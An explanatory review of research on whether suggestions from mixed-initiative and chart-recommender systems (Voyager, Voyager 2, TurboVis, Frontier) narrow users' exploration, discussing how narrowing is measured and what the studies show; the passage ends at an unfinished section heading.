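# Whether AI suggestions narrow what users think to try: evidence from mixed-initiative systems

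## Mixed-initiative systems and what "narrowing" means

A mixed-initiative system is software in which both the user and the program can start or propose the next step of a task. For example, as someone types a query into a search engine, the search box lists a few ways the query might end, and the person can click on one, edit it or keep typing. Each item on the list is a suggestion, meaning a possible next step or piece of content that the program shows and the user may take, change or ignore. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, starts from the same example in *Agency + Automation*, a lecture on mixed-initiative software. The user's typing guides the program's predictions, and the user can complete the query by choosing one.

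Mixed-initiative programs now propose charts to data analysts, phrases to writers, wordings to translators and images to designers, whereas plain automation does a task without the user. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) compares a car's automatic transmission, which changes gear by itself, with its safety systems, which monitor the blind spots together with the driver.

Suggestions can show users things they would never have come across. They can also keep users from trying what they would have tried alone. For example, someone who clicks on a suggested query never types the one they had started to think of. People have debated this trade-off since at least 1997.

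### Direct control against software agents

In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated twice before conference audiences, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts under the title *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect within a tenth of a second and can reverse it. His FilmFinder plotted 1,500 films by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to filter the films by length and type, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films remained.

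Shneiderman then showed a version of the software with the records of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age against the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. His team noticed some odd yellow lines and first took them for a bug. When they clicked on the lines, they found a group from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same narcotics charge, though nobody had been looking for drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people might notice in such a display. His case for user control was therefore also a claim that people who can see all the data and direct their own search find things no program would have proposed. He added that users who feel in control can take responsibility for their decisions.

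Maes argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits, run in the background and take the initiative. She said the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on one screen, and that most of its users had no training. One of her group's agents, Letizia, followed a person's browsing and read ahead from the current page for links that matched the person's interests. Another, Yenta, looked through users' e-mail and files and introduced people who shared a rare interest. Maes described such an introduction as suggesting something "you wouldn't have thought of yourself", the opposite of what Shneiderman predicted. But both agents worked from interests the user already had, so the scuba diver in her example hears about more scuba diving.

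Maes also partly agreed with the complaint that agents make users dumb, which she attributed mostly to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. A driver who leaves repairs to a mechanic never learns to fix cars, but Maes accepted that because she wanted to learn other things. Her answer works well for car repair but is weaker for an analyst or a novelist, whose job is mostly thinking of the next step.

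Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and she imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlights the areas of the display a particular user might like. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms so long as they stayed "below the table" and left the visible interface predictable. He ended by calling for controlled experiments and observations of real users doing real tasks. His general position has hardly changed since. In *Human-Centered AI*, a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls the debates, describes a design philosophy that starts from machine autonomy as dangerous, and says he expects "supertools" rather than machine teammates.

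In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out twelve design principles for the middle ground. He wrote that agents tended to guess users' goals badly, act at the wrong moment and give people too few chances to steer or correct them. His principles include letting users start and stop a service directly, limiting the harm from wrong guesses, doing less when the program is unsure, and assuming that people will want to finish or refine what the program has begun.

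Horvitz tried out the principles in LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook. When a user opens an e-mail, LookOut estimates how likely the user is to want to schedule something, then waits, asks the user or goes ahead, depending on the estimate. If it goes ahead, it searches the text for a date and time, opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment, which the user can edit and save. If it finds only "next week", it opens the calendar at that week and leaves the rest to the user.

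LookOut is designed for a user with a definite goal, and an e-mail about a meeting usually contains the right answer. None of the twelve principles concerns the options a user would have considered without the program's suggestions. This omission hardly matters for scheduling, but it matters a good deal for exploring a dataset or looking for an idea, where the user may not know beforehand what would count as a good result.

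### Heer's case for shared representations

Twenty years later, Heer took up these open-ended tasks in *Agency plus Automation* (2019). He objected that the long-standing focus on full automation gives up a promising design space in which computational help enriches people's intellectual work instead of replacing it. His argument depends on the drawbacks at both ends of the scale of automation.

Heer argues that automation can make people lose critical engagement and expertise in the subject. He also warns that automated methods may be inaccurate, or biased, as he adds in the 2021 version of the lecture, and that a poor model does damage once people act on its output. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue that when a decision-support program's analysis replaces a person's own, the person risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. These arguments give reasons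 to expect a loss but do not measure it.

Full user control has drawbacks. Much of the work is tedious; one data scientist told Heer's group in a 2012 interview study that they spent more than half their time integrating and cleaning data. People also make mistakes and bring biases, and they often lack an overview, so they give too much weight to whatever is in front of them. Heer warns of analysts who overlook faults in the data and fixate on particular relationships during exploration. An analyst without suggestions may therefore already be searching only a small part of the data, so a fair test of narrowing has to compare assisted people with real unassisted people, who also miss things.

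Heer's remedy is a shared representation, a common vocabulary for the steps of a task that a program can reason about and a person can easily edit. In a short note on the paper, Andy Matuschak says that either the human or the machine can create these representations, the human can adapt them, and the machine can understand them. Horvitz made a related point earlier in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), arguing that partners in a joint activity need to reach a shared understanding of the goal and of who contributes what, and when.

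Wrangler, a data-cleaning tool that Sean Kandel and colleagues presented in 2011, is an example. When the user highlights a feature of a messy table, the program predicts which transformations the user may want and previews their effect on the data. The user then picks one, adjusts it if necessary and confirms it. Transformations by both the user and the program are written in the same small purpose-built language, so the user can edit the program's suggestions and the program can learn from the user's actions. Heer applied the same scheme to chart recommendation and translation.

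Heer reports that Wrangler shortened the time people needed to specify their transformations. Suggestions helped with jobs that people found hard, such as writing extraction patterns and reshaping tables, while people did better with arbitrary formulas, which are hard for a program to infer. Users liked suggestions that followed a first move of their own, but they often ignored unprompted ones because they preferred to keep the initiative. According to Lulwah AlKulaib's 2020 summary, Heer's 2019 paper concludes that neither suggestions nor direct manipulation dominates and that fluently interleaving the two serves people best.

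Making suggestions editable lets users change what the program proposes, but it does less to ensure that they think of something else. People can stay close to an example or a first idea without noticing, even when they are free to edit it. Researchers call this tendency design fixation.

### Control and the feeling of control

Agency here means the user's actual control over what to try and what to choose. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of control, which can be mistaken. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, retells a sociologist's observation of taxi drivers in St. Louis who, when playing dice, threw hard for high numbers and gently for low ones. Moore also cites a survey of New York's pedestrian crossings, where most of the buttons had no effect because timers ran the lights, though most people who press such buttons never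 notice.

Suggestions can open the same gap. An analyst who clicks on one of five recommended charts may well feel in charge, even though the program chose the five. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration*, a 2022 review, describes intelligent systems that influence a person's decisions without diminishing the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), however, links highly automated systems to a weaker sense of agency, and a weaker sense of agency to less involvement, motivation and effort. The sense of agency is therefore worth measuring in its own right, because people who feel little of it may stop trying.

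A user's sense of agency is awkward to measure. Researchers can ask about it, but participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Moore describes how people perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, and an indirect test uses this effect. Neither method shows who determined the options. That requires a record of which options came up, who proposed each one and what the user did with it.

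### Five ways to measure narrowing

"Narrowing" has no settled meaning in this research. Sometimes it refers to a person's train of thought. TIME (2026) reports an experiment in which people with enough time for a task narrowed their thinking too early if they used AI from the start. Studies of mixed-initiative systems mostly count something more concrete, but they differ in what they count.

*Exploration breadth* is the number of different options one person looks at, whoever proposed them. A program can raise it by showing twenty recommended charts on a screen, before the analyst has done any thinking, so it matters whether a study counts all the charts displayed or only those the user did something with. Researchers must also decide when two options count as different. Two charts of the same variables, one with bars and one with dots, could be one option or two.

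*Self-initiated exploration* covers the options a person thinks of and tries without a suggestion. It relates most closely to the common worry that people will stop thinking for themselves, but it is hard to record reliably. Even when a log shows that an analyst built a chart by hand, it cannot rule out priming, in which something a person saw recently influences what they produce next. The chart may be a near copy of a suggestion from ten minutes earlier.

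*Individual diversity* is how much one person's ideas or outputs differ from each other, and *collective diversity* is how much the ideas or outputs of many people differ from each other. Both require a way to score the distance between two items, perhaps with human judges or a program that compares texts. A common procedure is to average these scores over pairs from the same person for individual diversity, and over pairs from different people for collective diversity. Individual diversity can be high even when everyone submits the same list of ideas, as long as the ideas on that list are varied.

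*Overreliance* is accepting a wrong or unsuitable suggestion. To measure it, an experimenter has to know which suggestions were bad and also look at what users did with the good ones, because someone who rejects everything scores zero on overreliance but also gets no help.

These measures can move in opposite directions in a single experiment. In an invented example, two analysts explore the same dataset. Without suggestions, analyst A builds charts 1, 2 and 3, and analyst B builds charts 4, 5 and 6. With a visualization recommender, a program that proposes charts for the user to inspect, both analysts look at charts 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, but each builds only one of them unprompted.

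| Invented example | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Charts that each analyst looks at (exploration breadth) | 3 | 5 |
| Charts that each analyst builds unprompted (self-initiated exploration) | 3 | 1 |
| Different charts that at least one analyst sees (a rough count for collective diversity) | 6 | 5 |

From the same session, a researcher who counts breadth will report that the recommender widened exploration by two thirds, while one who counts unprompted charts will report a fall of two thirds. The drop from six charts to five is small only because there are two analysts. If twenty analysts had each looked at three charts that nobody else saw, a common list of five would have cut the total from sixty to five. The drop comes from the list being shared. Had the program steered B to charts 4, 5, 10, 11 and 12 instead, the pair would have seen ten different charts, though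 each analyst would still have built only one unprompted.

Counting charts does not measure individual diversity. Suppose charts 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9 show sales and chart 3 shows staff turnover. If A puts every chart she looks at into her report, the recommender has given her a longer report on a single subject. Overreliance depends on whether the charts are sound. If chart 9 counts some customers twice and B uses it anyway, he has over-relied on the program, however many charts he looked at first.

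## Voyager and Voyager 2: recommended charts and data coverage

A table with fifteen columns can produce hundreds of charts, far more than most analysts will build by hand. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers at the University of Washington and the charting software company Tableau built two chart recommenders, Voyager and Voyager 2, to help people see more of their data. In experiments comparing each recommender with a manual tool, people looked at a wider range of charts with the recommender. But one participant in the second experiment worried about thinking less, and the researchers had no measurements that could confirm or rule this out.

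The experiments with Voyager and Voyager 2, and the follow-ups by other teams, date from 2015 to 2021. This early evidence comes from recommenders that used fixed rules and statistics rather than language models.

### Voyager and its manual rival

In *Voyager*, Wongsuphasawat, Moritz, Heer and colleagues (2015) start from the standard advice that analysts should look at each field (column) of a dataset before they study how fields relate. Many analysts skip this step because building charts by hand is tedious or because they settle on a question too early. The team therefore replaced chart building with browsing.

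When a user loads a dataset about cars into Voyager, a gallery opens with one summary chart for each field. If the user selects horsepower, the gallery shows charts of horsepower alone, then charts that each combine horsepower with one unselected field. Voyager shows different fields before it offers different charts of the same fields, to encourage people to see more of the data.

The team built PoleStar, a manual tool modeled on Tableau, to compare with Voyager. Users drag fields onto "shelves" for horizontal position, vertical position, color and so on, and PoleStar draws the one chart they describe. PoleStar users can also build any chart that Voyager recommends.

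Sixteen students explored one dataset with each tool, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. One dataset covered 3,201 movies and the other 10,000 collisions between aircraft and wildlife. The researchers measured breadth of exploration by counting *field sets*, which are distinct combinations of fields, regardless of how they are charted.

Voyager displayed about 3.2 times as many field sets per session as PoleStar (about 100 versus 31), and people interacted with about 1.5 times as many (about 41 versus 27). Of the 179 charts participants bookmarked in Voyager, 124 included a field that the program had added.

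Fifteen of the sixteen participants preferred Voyager for exploring, and fifteen preferred PoleStar for answering a specific question, partly because Voyager gave users no way to build an arbitrary chart. One participant also described working differently in the two tools, looking through ready-made charts for patterns in Voyager but having to "think first about what questions" to ask in PoleStar before building the charts.

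### How Voyager 2 makes a suggestion

*Voyager 2* (Wongsuphasawat, Qu and colleagues, 2017) combines the two ways of working in one program. The user builds a chart on shelves, as in PoleStar, and a panel of "related views" appears beneath it. Some related views summarize the same data with averages or counts, some add one more field, and some draw the same fields differently. Before the user builds a chart, the panel shows a summary of every field.

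Voyager 2 generates its suggestions with CompassQL, a language for describing charts. A description lists the type of mark (points, bars or lines), the fields, and the visual property that represents each field. Any of these entries can be a wildcard, written as a question mark, for which the program tries every possible value. To make suggestions, Voyager 2 copies the description of the user's current chart, replaces some entries with wildcards or adds new wildcards, and sends the result to the CompassQL engine with instructions for sorting the resulting charts.

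Take the cars dataset, which has 406 cars and nine fields. An analyst has built a scatterplot of horsepower against miles per gallon. To suggest charts with one more field, Voyager 2 sends a query like this:

| Part of the query | Value |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | Horsepower |
| Vertical position | Miles per gallon |
| Additional field | Any categorical field |
| Visual property for the additional field | Open |
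| Type of mark | Open |
| Treat as near-duplicates | Charts with the same fields |
| Pick from each group | The chart that is easiest to read |
| Order of the results | Same order as the list of fields |

The engine then fills in the open entries one at a time and checks the unfinished chart against a list of rules after each step (Wongsuphasawat, 2018, *Augmenting Exploratory Data Analysis with Visualization Recommendation*). If the chart breaks a rule, the engine abandons it and goes back to try another value.

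Suppose the engine has chosen origin, the region where a car was made, as the additional field. Horsepower and miles per gallon already occupy the two axes, so origin has to appear as color, shape, size or separate panels. The rules exclude size because a bigger dot suggests a larger quantity, and origin is a category. They also exclude bars, which do not suit a plot of individual cars with a quantity on each axis. Shape is acceptable for origin, which has three values, but not for the model name. CompassQL has only six shapes, and the 406 cars have at least 68 names, since no name occurs more than six times.

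The engine is left with several scatterplots that show origin as color, as shape or in panels. Because they all use the same three fields, the engine groups them and shows the user only the best one. It scores charts with rules drawn from research on how accurately people read different visual properties, adjusted for how much space a chart takes up. Here the colored scatterplot scores highest. The engine does the same for the other categorical fields and lists the top charts by field name. In the paper's walk-through, the analyst sees from the colored scatterplot that the powerful cars with low mileage are mostly American.

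This procedure doesn't check whether a chart contains an interesting pattern. Suggestions are listed by field name, and two analysts who build the same chart will get the same suggestions in the same order. That could reduce diversity across analysts, but both Voyager studies measured breadth for each person separately. The suggestions also depend heavily on where the user starts. An analyst who begins with horsepower and miles per gallon keeps seeing those two fields until they clear the chart or build another.

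Voyager 2 also lets users set wildcards themselves. An analyst can drag a wildcard for "any quantitative field" onto two open shelves and get a scatterplot of every pair, or ten charts for a dataset with five such fields. The analyst chooses what kinds of fields to compare and the program draws the charts, whereas with related views the program also selects what to vary.

The two features share one language, so a button can turn a group of related views into the equivalent wildcard query for the user to edit. Heer recommends this kind of shared representation. It also complicates the idea of self-initiated exploration, because a user who asks for all pairs of quantities has thought of the question even if they had none of the ten charts in mind.

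### The 2017 experiment

The researchers tested Voyager 2 much as they had tested Voyager, with the same two datasets and a new group of 16 people: eleven graduate students, two researchers and three software engineers. All had analyzed data before, and none had seen these datasets. Each person used Voyager 2 on one dataset and PoleStar on the other, in varying order, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers also added filters and some automatic chart formatting to PoleStar, so that the tools differed only in Voyager 2's related views and wildcards.

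Participants were asked to explore the data comprehensively, think aloud and bookmark charts that gave them an insight. They knew they would have to summarize their findings from the bookmarks at the end.

| Average per session | Voyager 2 | PoleStar |
|---|---|---|
| Field sets shown | 102 | 23 |
| Field sets the user interacted with | 41 | 17 |
| Share of all fields shown | 98% | 80% |
| Share of all fields the user interacted with | 93% | 79% |

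All four differences are statistically significant. The difference in the last row amounts to Voyager 2 users examining about two more fields than PoleStar users in a dataset of 14 or 15. Twelve of the 16 participants interacted with at least 90% of the fields in Voyager 2, compared with five in PoleStar. The datasets were not unusually small, since Wongsuphasawat's interviews with 18 analysts suggest that people typically cut a dataset down to 10 or 20 fields before exploring it.

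The gain in combinations is larger but harder to interpret. People interacted with about 41 different sets of fields in both Voyager and Voyager 2, compared with 27 in PoleStar in the first experiment and 17 in the second. The ratio to PoleStar therefore rose from 1.5 to 2.4 because the PoleStar figure fell. Part of that drop may come from a change in counting, since in 2015 the researchers treated every chart built in PoleStar as one the user had interacted with. Even 41 sets is less than a tenth of the 575 sets of one, two or three that can be formed from fifteen fields.

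The number of bookmarked charts did not differ significantly between Voyager 2 and PoleStar. Of the 144 charts participants bookmarked in Voyager 2, 62 (43.1%) came from related views, 32 (22.2%) from wildcards and 50 (34.7%) from charts specified without wildcards. Wongsuphasawat and colleagues take this as a sign that related views and wildcards helped people find interesting charts, and they are probably right. But PoleStar users built all of their bookmarked charts themselves. If the total stayed about the same and Voyager 2 suggested two fifths of the charts people bookmarked, then those suggestions probably replaced some charts that people would have built. A later experiment with a tool called TurboVis measured this shift more directly.

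The steady bookmark total may also be a poor measure of how many good charts people came across. Someone who has to present their bookmarks aloud has a reason to keep the list short, and about nine charts may have been enough for a summary.

On average, participants rated their analysis as equally comprehensive with both tools, even though they had left about a fifth of the fields unexamined with PoleStar. The result supports Heer's warning that analysts working alone already miss things. It also means that people's own ratings are a poor measure of how widely they explored.

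Voyager 2 resolved the main complaint about its predecessor. Fifteen of the 16 participants found it more valuable than PoleStar for exploration, and this time nobody strongly preferred either tool for answering specific questions.

### "I start thinking less"

One participant praised the related views but called them "spoiling", explaining that "I start thinking less", and was not sure this was a good thing. The authors ended their discussion of the results by asking whether always having relevant suggestions at hand erodes an analyst's independent thought, and with what consequences.

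The comment could mean at least two things. One is that people thought less about building summary charts, which Voyager 2 supplied automatically and which had taken up most of another participant's PoleStar session. That would be no great loss. It would be more serious if people stopped coming up with their own questions. A participant in the 2015 study reported the opposite, saying that Voyager offered "options I wouldn't have thought about on my own".

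Wongsuphasawat returned to the comment in a dissertation a year later. Automation can free analysts from routine work to concentrate on interpreting the data, but it may also lead them to accept recommendations and think less critically. Wongsuphasawat asks whether related views make analysts complacent or draw them toward chance patterns, and calls for longer-term studies of analysts.

The 2017 experiment could not settle the matter, because the researchers measured coverage and not independent thought.

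A comparison of Voyager 2 with *DataSite* (Cui, Badam and colleagues, 2018) shows how much coverage depends on the display. DataSite runs statistical tests on a dataset in the background and posts the results as short written notices, such as a correlation between two fields. The chart appears only when the user clicks on a notice. Twelve people used both systems for 20 minutes each. Voyager 2 showed them more field sets on average (54, against 43 in DataSite), but they interacted with slightly fewer (26 against 30). Cui and colleagues attribute the difference in charts shown to Voyager 2 displaying its charts by default.

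Counting interactions is better, but most of them were mouse movements. None of these studies tracked people's eyes, so the researchers treated a mouse resting on a chart as a sign of attention. The mouse had to rest there for half a second in the Voyager study and for more than three seconds in the study by Cui and colleagues. The Washington team considers its count conservative, since people can read a chart without touching it. But people can also leave the mouse on one chart while reading another, which is more likely when the screen shows many charts than when it shows only one.

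Most importantly, there is no baseline for what the analysts would have wanted to know without suggestions. The researchers chose not to ask for questions in advance because they feared that participants would then stick to them, which was sensible in a study of coverage. Recordings of participants thinking aloud might contain some of this information, but the published analysis deals with usage logs, ratings and written comments.

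The researchers also tested Voyager 2 as a whole, with related views and wildcards both switched on, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The two could plausibly have opposite effects on independent thought, because related views suggest a next step, whereas wildcards require the user to decide what should vary.

Counting the charts people build by hand would not fully solve the problem either, because suggestions can prime people to build similar charts. All twelve people in the DataSite comparison built charts that resembled ones they had already seen in the program's notices, and eight of them turned to the notices when they ran out of ideas.

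### Breadth depends on the recommender

Chart recommenders, including Voyager 2, differ in how wide a range of charts they suggest. Zeng, Moh and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation-Focused Framework for Visualization Recommendation Algorithms*, treat all possible charts of a dataset as a network in which neighboring charts differ by one change. By default, Voyager looks only at charts one step away from the user's current chart, so it covers those well but leaves most of the network unexplored.

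To test how much the search and ranking methods matter, Zeng and colleagues put four algorithms behind the same interface, combining two search methods with two ranking methods. Breadth-first search considers every chart one field away from the current one, while depth-first search keeps adding fields along one path, up to three in total. CompassQL ranks charts higher if they are easy to read, and the newer Dziban also ranks them higher if they look similar to the current chart. Breadth-first search with CompassQL works much like Voyager.

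Each of the 72 participants used one algorithm on either the movie or the wildlife data. In one task, they predicted an outcome, such as which kinds of movies would be most successful. Breadth-first search showed them about 14 more combinations of fields than depth-first search on the movie data and about 12 more on the wildlife data. Dziban showed more chart designs than CompassQL but not reliably more combinations of fields, so whether it appears to offer greater breadth depends on which of the two is counted.

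People interacted with a similar number of field sets under all four algorithms, and their accuracy and speed on two tasks with a definite answer were also similar. Zeng and colleagues conclude that showing people more does not necessarily lead them to engage with more. With only nine people for each combination of algorithm and dataset, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group without suggestions, so it compares the recommenders only with each other.

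The way a program labels its suggestions also matters. For *Deconstructing Categorization in Visualization Recommendation* (2021), Lee, Setlur and colleagues built Frontier, which sorts recommended charts into rows by how they differ from the current chart. "Enhance" adds a field, "Filter" shows the same chart for part of the data, and "Pivot" swaps one field for another. In a study of 24 people at a software company, half used Frontier and half saw the same charts shuffled into a single unlabeled grid.

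In a half-hour of open exploration, the Frontier group drew 171 insights from recommended charts and the other group drew 96. One person in the Frontier group got stuck, compared with three in the other group. Since both groups had the same charts available, the labels and the ordering must account for the difference, unless the Frontier group happened to be better at the task.

Participants found Enhance and Filter most useful and Pivot least useful. But they often swapped fields by hand (14 times), so Lee and colleagues suspected that people prefer to make some moves themselves. Enhance and Filter keep every field of the current chart, while Pivot drops one, so participants most valued suggestions that kept them on the subject they had already chosen. Voyager 2's suggestions to add a field are Enhance suggestions.

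The Frontier study also contains the most direct sign of narrowing in this early research. In a warm-up task, participants had to decide which of four groups of cars included more eight-cylinder models, but Frontier's Filter row displayed charts for only three. Many participants who relied on the recommendations answered from those three charts and never checked the fourth group. Another participant, who used the unlabeled grid, had come to trust the program to show anything interesting. When it did not, they assumed there was nothing to find and moved on to another hypothesis.

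Lee and colleagues describe both cases as over-reliance, though neither quite fits the usual meaning because the charts on the screen were accurate. The users' mistake was to treat the list as complete. Counting the charts viewed would not detect this, nor would checking whether users accepted wrong suggestions. Lee and colleagues do not say how many people skipped the fourth group, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

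*How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025) cites earlier work by Parsons and colleagues in which practitioners thought chart recommendations constrained their creativity and might cause fixation. It also cites a finding by Bako and colleagues that designers tend not to use built-in chart recommenders much, which limits both the benefit and the harm.

Newer recommenders have moved away from Voyager 2's fixed rules. *HAIChart* (2024) describes a system that adjusts its recommendations over several rounds of user feedback. Seventeen people tried it alongside Voyager 2 and a tool based on a language model. Such a system might serve each analyst better, but it could also keep returning to whatever the analyst liked first. According to *Ptolemy* (2026), chart recommenders typically don't track what an analyst has explored or what remains unexplored. This is true of Voyager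 2, whose related views depend only on the current chart. Ptolemy instead places the steps of an analysis on a map, so the analyst can see related steps nearby or deliberately move to a different region.

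## TurboVis: more charts seen, fewer built by the analyst

The Voyager experiments measured how much of a dataset people saw, but not whether suggestions replaced charts people would have built themselves. *Exploring the "Double-Edged Sword" Effect of Auto-Insight Recommendation in Exploratory Data Analysis* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring this. In the study, 18 bank analysts explored data with and without suggestions in a program called TurboVis. With suggestions, the analysts inspected about three times as many charts and built somewhat fewer by hand.

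### How TurboVis finds an "auto-insight"

In TurboVis, as in PoleStar, the user drags attributes (fields) onto the axes. The program draws a suitable chart and lists alternatives. Unlike Voyager 2, one version of TurboVis also searches the dataset for patterns, which Li and colleagues call auto-insights.

TurboVis first identifies each attribute's type, such as number or date. It then checks which templates each pair of attributes fits. A template specifies the attribute types it needs, the statistic to compute and the chart to draw. If the statistic passes a preset threshold, TurboVis suggests the chart.

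| Type of auto-insight | What TurboVis looks for |
|---|---|
| Trend | A quantity that clearly rises or falls over time |
| Correlation | Two quantities that tend to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions |
| Distribution comparison | Two groups with significantly different spreads of values |
| Clusters and outliers | Records that group together or stand apart when the program condenses several attributes into a flat map |

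In a dataset about cars, for example, weight and miles per gallon are both quantities, so the pair fits the correlation template. TurboVis computes Spearman's correlation coefficient, which measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as the other rises. Heavy cars tend to get fewer miles per gallon, so the pair passes the threshold. TurboVis then shows the user a scatterplot and a sentence saying that the two attributes are strongly correlated.

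TurboVis shows suggestions in two places. A panel lists all the auto-insights in the dataset, and users can open it before they build anything. When the user starts a chart by dragging an attribute onto one axis, TurboVis also lists the auto-insights that involve that attribute and may fill the other axis with a correlated one. A user who wanted a different attribute there then has to delete the suggested one.

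Searching every pair of attributes can turn up relationships that are only chance. A dataset with 18 attributes has 153 pairs. If none were related and one unrelated pair in twenty passed the threshold, TurboVis would still suggest about eight. *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research* (2018) warns that automatic analysis can lead people to draw more unsupported conclusions from charts, and cites a description of such tools as "p-hacking machines". P-hacking means trying many analyses until one happens to look significant.

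Li and colleagues note that TurboVis can't recommend patterns involving several attributes at once. Its correlation template would also never suggest a chart showing that national income and generosity are unrelated, though an analyst might find that surprising.

### The experiment

The 18 analysts worked at an internet bank and explored data almost every day. Most had two to five years of experience. Li and colleagues gave them two datasets. One ranked countries by happiness and included attributes such as income, freedom and generosity, a kind of data the analysts rarely worked with. The other came from a Chinese bank's annual report, had 18 financial attributes, and was closer to their daily work.

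The researchers split each dataset in two. Each analyst spent 15 minutes exploring one half with suggestions and 15 minutes exploring the other without. Some analysts had suggestions in the first session and others in the second. TurboVis logged their actions, and a chart counted as inspected if the analyst loaded, selected or edited it, or added it to a dashboard.

| Average per session | Without suggestions | With suggestions | p-value |
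|---|---|---|---|
| Charts inspected, happiness data | 12.61 | 45.33 | < .001 |
| Charts inspected, bank data | 15.44 | 44.11 | < .001 |
| Charts built by hand, happiness data | 6.61 | 4.50 | .03 |
| Charts built by hand, bank data | 9.94 | 8.67 | .081 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if suggestions had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below .05.

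Every analyst inspected more charts with suggestions, on both datasets. This follows from the test statistic, which is as extreme as it can be with 18 people.

The fall in hand-built charts is less certain. Li and colleagues ran eight significance tests and report no correction for their number, though each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides .05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about .006. The p-value for the happiness data was .03, well above that, and it would narrowly miss the threshold of .025 that would apply if the two tests of hand-built charts were the only ones. The average still fell on both datasets, so suggestions probably did replace some hand-built charts, but a study of 18 people is too small to estimate how many.

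### Lost time or lost questions

The short sessions may explain much of the fall. In a 15-minute session, time spent on suggestions leaves less time for building charts. On average, analysts spent 2.88 minutes browsing auto-insights in the happiness data and 1.97 minutes in the bank data. If these are totals per session, and analysts spent the remaining time building charts at the same pace as they did without suggestions, they would have built about 5.3 charts from the happiness data and 8.6 from the bank data.

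The actual figures were 4.5 and 8.67. Lost time could therefore account for the whole fall on the bank data and more than half of the fall on the happiness data. That leaves less than one chart per session unexplained. An analyst with a whole afternoon might look through the suggestions and then build as many charts as before.

Li and colleagues interpret the fall differently, writing that participants showed less desire to explore the data on their own. But one analyst described being interrupted. The analyst had meant to plot acceleration against cylinders to see what would appear, "but the recommended auto-insights grabbed my attention". Both attributes come from the tutorial's cars dataset, so this probably happened before the measured sessions.

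This analyst had already thought of a chart, but the suggestion got in the way of trying it. The analyst did less self-initiated exploration, but didn't fail to come up with ideas. Li and colleagues suspect that suggestions are too tempting because they take so little effort to read. They don't report whether the analyst later went back to the original plan.

The number of hand-built charts is also only a rough measure of independent questions. In the Frontier study, Lee and colleagues watched a participant build an already familiar chart by hand so that the program would list similar ones. Three others picked suggested charts that were close to what they wanted and adjusted them. A count of hand-built charts would include the familiar chart, which answered no new question, and could miss the adjusted ones, even though those participants knew what they wanted to see.

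*Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a later experiment, found no clear sign that suggestions replaced people's own choices. In it, 87 people chose attributes for a sales analysis from a list of 33. Some could ask for up to ten suggestions, one at a time, while a control group received none. People whose suggestions came from an unnamed source selected a median of 10.5 attributes, compared with 6 in the control group. The median number of suggested attributes they selected was only 3, so they probably chose at least as many others as the control group. They also interacted with more attributes (a median of 20.5, compared with 16). But picking attributes from a visible list takes less imagination than thinking of a chart, and each group had only 17 or 18 people.

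Two newer experiments with charting tools based on language models can't measure substitution because neither included a condition without suggestions. In *VisCanvas* (2026), 20 students explored data on a canvas where they could ask for three to five written ideas for the next step. Of the 91 new branches that led to a chart, 37 (41%) came from suggestions they adopted, which is close to the share of bookmarked charts that came from Voyager 2's related views. But the comparison tool also offered suggestions from the same model, so the experiment can't rule out that the students would have thought of many of those branches themselves.

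*Intelligent Drill-Down* (2026) compares basic suggestions with a fuller set that includes written insights. Twenty people explored an average of 4.0 views with the fuller set and 3.0 with the basic one, and recorded 6.6 insights compared with 3.9. The researchers counted only insights that participants had themselves confirmed in the data. This guards against copying without checking, but someone can confirm an insight without having thought of the question behind it.

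### Did the suggestions bias exploration?

Li and colleagues also conclude that suggestions "bias" analysts toward certain chart types. With suggestions, 46.5% of the charts in the happiness sessions and 36% in the bank sessions belonged to the four suggested types. Both shares were significantly higher than without suggestions.

Part of this rise comes from counting suggested charts together with the ones the analyst builds. Suppose an analyst builds ten charts without suggestions, two of which show correlations, a type the tool suggests. With suggestions, the same analyst builds the same ten charts and also looks at ten suggested ones. The share of suggested types rises from 20% to 60%, even though the analyst hasn't dropped any charts.

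The number of charts outside the suggested types is a more useful measure. Multiplying the charts inspected by the share outside those types gives about 24 such charts per session for the happiness data and 28 for the bank data. Without suggestions, analysts inspected only 12.61 and 15.44 charts of any type. By this calculation, suggestions widened exploration even outside the types that TurboVis recommends.

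However, the share and the total may not cover the same charts. Li and colleagues define the share using charts logged as manual or auto-insights, while the total can also include charts from the ordinary list of alternatives. The estimate of 24 also looks too high. None of those 24 charts can be auto-insights, because all auto-insights belong to the suggested types. Analysts built only 4.5 charts by hand, so about 20 would have to come from the list of alternatives. Without suggestions, analysts inspected only about six charts that they had not built by hand.

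If the share covers only manual charts and auto-insights, analysts inspected at most 4.5 charts outside the suggested types in an average happiness session, and that number may well have fallen. The published averages fit either reading, so they show that the mix of charts changed but not that analysts neglected anything.

Li and colleagues counted only charts, though it would help to know which attributes and combinations the analysts looked at. They also didn't compare the analysts with one another, so, as with Voyager 2, we don't know whether shared suggestions made the analysts' work more alike.

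### Familiar data and clear questions

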